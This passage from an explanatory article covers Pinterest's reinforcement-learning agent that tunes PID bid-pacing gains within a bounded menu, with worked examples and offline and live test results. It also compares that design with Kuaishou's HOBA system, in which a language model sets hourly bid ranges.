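The error $e_t$ is the shortfall as a share of the target, so spending 1.50 dollars instead of 2 gives an error of 0.25. If we count time in updates, the controller calculates

$$u_t = k_p\,e_t + k_i\sum_{j\le t} e_j + k_d\,(e_t-e_{t-1}), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t\,\exp(u_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the bid. The first two terms respond to the present and accumulated errors, as in Meta's simple controller, and the third to the latest change. The numbers $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ are known as gains.

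Suppose the bid is $2.00, the current error is 0.25, the errors so far add up to 0.6, and the error has just risen by 0.1. Multiplying the three error values by gains of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 gives 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. These add up to 0.09, so the new bid is $2.00 × exp(0.09), or about $2.19.

Because the error is a percentage, large and small campaigns can share the same gains, and Chen writes that they usually do. But gains that suit one market can make bids swing up and down or respond too slowly in another. Pinterest runs hundreds of thousands of campaigns, so one set of gains is unlikely to suit them all.

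Live tests at Snap show how much the strength of a controller's response matters. For campaigns with small budgets, Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025), in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, tested a controller that makes larger corrections for larger errors. A sensitive version increased the average gap between planned and actual spending by 88 percent compared with the existing controller, because spending kept surging and collapsing. A slower version reduced the gap by 13 percent once spending was steady. However, campaigns with this version took nearly half a day to get up to speed and badly underspent in the meantime.

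### Nine settings for each campaign

Pinterest's agent multiplies the default gains $k_p$ and $k_i$ by $1-\alpha$, 1 or $1+\alpha$. It leaves $k_d$ alone because the change in the error is a noisy signal. Three choices for each of two gains make nine settings. Zhou and colleagues use α = 0.2 as their example, which allows changes of up to 20 percent. In the calculation above, the nine settings would lead to these bids, in dollars:

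| | $k_i$ 20% lower | Default $k_i$ | $k_i$ 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_p$ 20% lower | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.18 |
| Default $k_p$ | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| $k_p$ 20% higher | 2.20 | 2.21 | 2.22 |

The highest and lowest bids differ by only about 3 percent after one update. A higher gain raises the bid faster when a campaign is behind schedule and cuts it faster when the campaign is ahead. Its effect on a whole day's spending therefore depends on the campaign and the market, and the agent has to learn that effect from data.

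### Two Q-values and a changing weight

At the start of each day, the agent observes the campaign's remaining days, its daily budget, its planned spending over the day and the previous day's results. A neural network then gives each setting two Q-values. One estimates the share of the allocated budget that the campaign will spend, and the other estimates its cost per click.

Both are relative to the default controller. If $v$ is the result with a given setting and $v_{\text{prod}}$ is the estimated result with the default, the network learns to predict

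$$r = \frac{v-v_{\text{prod}}}{v_{\text{prod}}}.$$

A drop from $1.00 to $0.98 per click and a drop from $50 to $49 both count as −2 percent. With raw dollar values, errors on campaigns with expensive clicks would dominate training.

The agent combines the two estimates into a score:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q^{\text{bu}}(s,a) - \beta(d)\,Q^{\text{cpc}}(s,a).$$

Here $d$ is the number of days left, and the weight β sets how much cost matters. Early in a campaign, unspent money rolls over to later days, so the campaign can wait for cheaper clicks. Money left when the campaign ends goes unspent, so Pinterest reduces β linearly over the last seven days. The example below shows how this can change the choice.

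| Setting | Budget use | Cost per click | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | +2% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Default | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1% | −3% | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

Setting B scores highest when cost has its full weight, and setting A does once that weight has fallen by half.

The Q-values cover only a single day because the discount factor is 0. The agent can't learn that money saved today will buy clicks tomorrow, so engineers have to account for this by hand when they set β. Setting β by hand also lets them change the trade-off between spending and cost without retraining the network.

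The agent keeps the few settings with the highest scores and picks one of them at random, favoring higher scores. If the top three settings scored 2, 1 and 0, it might pick them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time.

It then writes the chosen gains for every campaign into a lookup table, which stays fixed for 24 hours. The live bidder reads this table instead of running the neural network. This is fast and takes little compute, and engineers could check the whole table for errors before using it. But if a campaign's market changes during the day, its settings stay the same until the next day. Zhou and colleagues are exploring hourly or faster updates, which would require running the network in the live system.

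### A separate budget for random trials

To learn what the settings do, Pinterest reserves part of each campaign's budget for exploration. This part has its own users and bids, and every day it gets one of the nine settings, chosen uniformly at random. The learned policy controls the rest of the budget.

The split limits how much money exploration can waste. Zhou and colleagues don't give the real share, but if a campaign with a daily budget of 100 dollars reserved 5 percent for exploration, a bad random setting could affect only 5 dollars a day. Alibaba's live exploration instead relied on estimates of how much value an unusual bid would lose.

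A small budget, however, produces little evidence. At about 1 dollar per click, 5 dollars buys five clicks, and one click more or less changes the measured cost per click by roughly 20 percent. The differences between settings are probably much smaller than that, so the agent can detect them only by combining data from a great many campaigns.

### Offline tests of the design

Zhou and colleagues trained the network on 21 days of random trials and tested it on another seven. They reweighted the logged results to estimate how each policy would have performed, then averaged the estimates over five training runs.

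Learning relative changes worked better than learning raw values. On a campaign's last day, when the policy favors spending, learning relative changes raised estimated revenue by 2.77 percent, compared with 0.08 percent for raw values. On earlier days, learning relative changes lowered estimated cost per click by 3.02 percent, compared with 2.17 percent for raw values.

They also compared three ways to reduce the weight on cost, using campaigns in their last seven days:

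| How the weight falls | Revenue | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptly, one day before the end | −1.11% | −1.23% |
| In a straight line | +0.05% | −0.34% |
| Along an S-shaped curve | +1.41% | +0.49% |

Pinterest chose the straight line because it was the only option that lowered cost without lowering revenue. The estimated revenue gain is so close to zero that a different week of data could easily have reversed it. An advertiser who cares most about cost would prefer the abrupt change, and one who wants to spend the whole budget would prefer the curve.

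### Live results

In a seven-day A/B test against the default controller, cost per click fell by a statistically significant 0.25 percent, and revenue was flat. At that rate, an advertiser spending 1,000 dollars at 1 dollar per click would get two or three extra clicks. The offline test had estimated a saving about twelve times as large, 3.02 percent, for days before the final day of a campaign. The two tests covered different groups of campaigns, but the gap suggests that the offline figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting gains.

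| Campaigns in the A/B test | Revenue | Clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Flat | +0.19% | −0.25% |
| Those that ended during the test | +0.43% | +0.25% | +0.18% |

Campaigns that ended during the test spent more of their budgets, as Pinterest intended, but each click cost more. Advertisers paid 0.43 percent more for 0.25 percent more clicks, so the additional clicks cost about 1.7 times the average price. That may suit an advertiser who wants as many clicks as the budget allows, but one who would rather keep the money is worse off. These changes could be due to chance, since Zhou and colleagues don't report them as statistically significant.

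The results by campaign type are harder to interpret. Cost per click fell by 0.66 percent for low-budget campaigns and 0.90 percent for high-budget ones, but by only 0.25 percent overall. The changes in clicks and cost per click imply that spending fell in both groups, although total revenue was flat. The most likely explanation is that the breakdown leaves out a middle group with weaker results.

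After the launch, Pinterest kept a small share of traffic on the default gains for two months. Compared with this holdout, campaigns with at least seven days left had a 0.98 percent lower cost per click and used 0.59 percent less of their budgets. Campaigns with fewer than seven days left had a 0.72 percent lower cost per click and used 0.60 percent more of their budgets. The weight should produce this pattern, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the differences for significance because the holdout was so small, and they treat the A/B test as the better estimate.

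### What the bounds guarantee

With α = 0.2, each gain always stays between 80 and 120 percent of its default. Changes can't build up from day to day because the agent multiplies the default rather than the previous day's setting. If it could instead raise the previous day's gain by 20 percent each day, the gain would double in four days.

Spending and cost have no such bound. Suppose clicks are reported late, and a campaign appears to be 25 percent behind schedule for 40 updates in a row. With a $k_p$ of 0.2, the proportional term alone multiplies the bid by 7.4. Raising $k_p$ by 20 percent, to 0.24, increases that multiplier to 11.0, which makes the bid 49 percent higher. Chen warns that delayed clicks can cause overspending in this way. A small increase in the bid can also raise spending sharply if many rivals' bids are close together, because the campaign outbids them all at once. A budget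 stop would cap total spending, but the clicks could still be too expensive.

The menu therefore makes large failures less likely, but not impossible, by keeping the controller close to one that already works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Pinterest system, in which an agent learned to choose among 1,000 preset combinations of the weights that rank ads, with random trials on at most 0.5 percent of requests. When the reward included both revenue and value to users, the click-through rate rose by 9.7 percent in the part of the traffic that the agent controlled, and revenue didn't change significantly. When the team rewarded revenue alone, the same menu didn't prevent the conversion rate there from falling by 6.3 percent.

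Yang and colleagues also report that larger menus and continuous settings failed in training. They tried those options only with an actor-critic learner, which also failed with the 1,000 presets. The successful version used a different algorithm, so the tests don't separate the effect of menu size from that of the algorithm and aren't clear evidence for keeping a menu small.

A menu can offer a stronger guarantee when engineers know the system's equations. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built such a menu for a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. They included only gains for which they could prove that the drone's errors stay bounded, and every policy they tested kept it within the safe range. The proof gives each controller its own safe region, but it doesn't cover every sequence of choices, because switching between two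 stable controllers can make a system unstable. An ad auction is much harder to certify because nobody has reliable equations for how rivals and shoppers will behave.

Pinterest could instead check for bad settings during the day. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) describes a method that first records a cautious controller's total error over a run. If a new setting's running error exceeds that benchmark, a supervisor immediately switches back to the cautious controller. The paper tests this only in simulation, and in an auction the supervisor would also need to distinguish errors caused by a bad setting from those caused by a bad day across the whole market. Zhou and colleagues describe no such fallback, so a poor setting could stay in use until the next day's table replaces it.

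### A menu of whole bidders

HOBA, the Kuaishou bidding system covered earlier, chooses among complete bidders trained offline instead of settings for one controller. Its agent can therefore make larger changes than Pinterest's, such as replacing a PID controller with a different kind of bidder. It can also undo a bad choice after two minutes, while Pinterest's agent has to wait a day.

The limits on HOBA's bids are looser. The language model that sets the permitted range each hour can choose any range between 0.1 and 3 times the advertiser's target cost. With a target of 5 dollars per purchase, it could allow bids from 0.50 to 15 dollars per purchase. Software checks the model's output. If the output is invalid, the software asks again up to three times, then returns to the last valid settings if none of the answers is valid. The 20 percent limit on each change doesn't stop bids from climbing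 step by step to the top of the hourly range.

HOBA's menu also changes over time. The system regularly copies its best bidder, trains the copy on recent data and adds it to the menu. It also blends pairs of bidders and drops any that perform poorly. The new bidders have a much shorter record than the originals, which weakens the argument that the agent can choose only tested options. A company could keep the menu fixed and lose little. In AuctionNet, the simulated ad market, removing the new bidders lowered the score by 2.5 percent, while removing the agent's ability to choose lowered it by 10.7 percent.

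Wu and colleagues all work at Kuaishou, though they describe the site of their live test only as "a major advertising platform". The full results for the second week of the launch, 8 to 14 December 2025, cover 4,982 campaigns.

| Measure | Existing system | HOBA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending in campaigns that met their cost target | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Value of conversions | $18.5 million | $20.0 million |
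| Conversion value per dollar spent | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| Share of budget spent | 94.2% | 97.8% |

Wu and colleagues describe the first result as a 3.6 percent improvement, a relative figure equivalent to 3.2 percentage points. About half of the 8.1 percent gain in conversion value came from spending more of the advertisers' budgets, and the rest from getting more value per dollar.

These gains are much larger than Pinterest's, but the companies used different measures and started from different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a menu of bidders works better than a menu of settings. Even with HOBA's bounds, campaigns responsible for 6.8 percent of spending missed the cost target.
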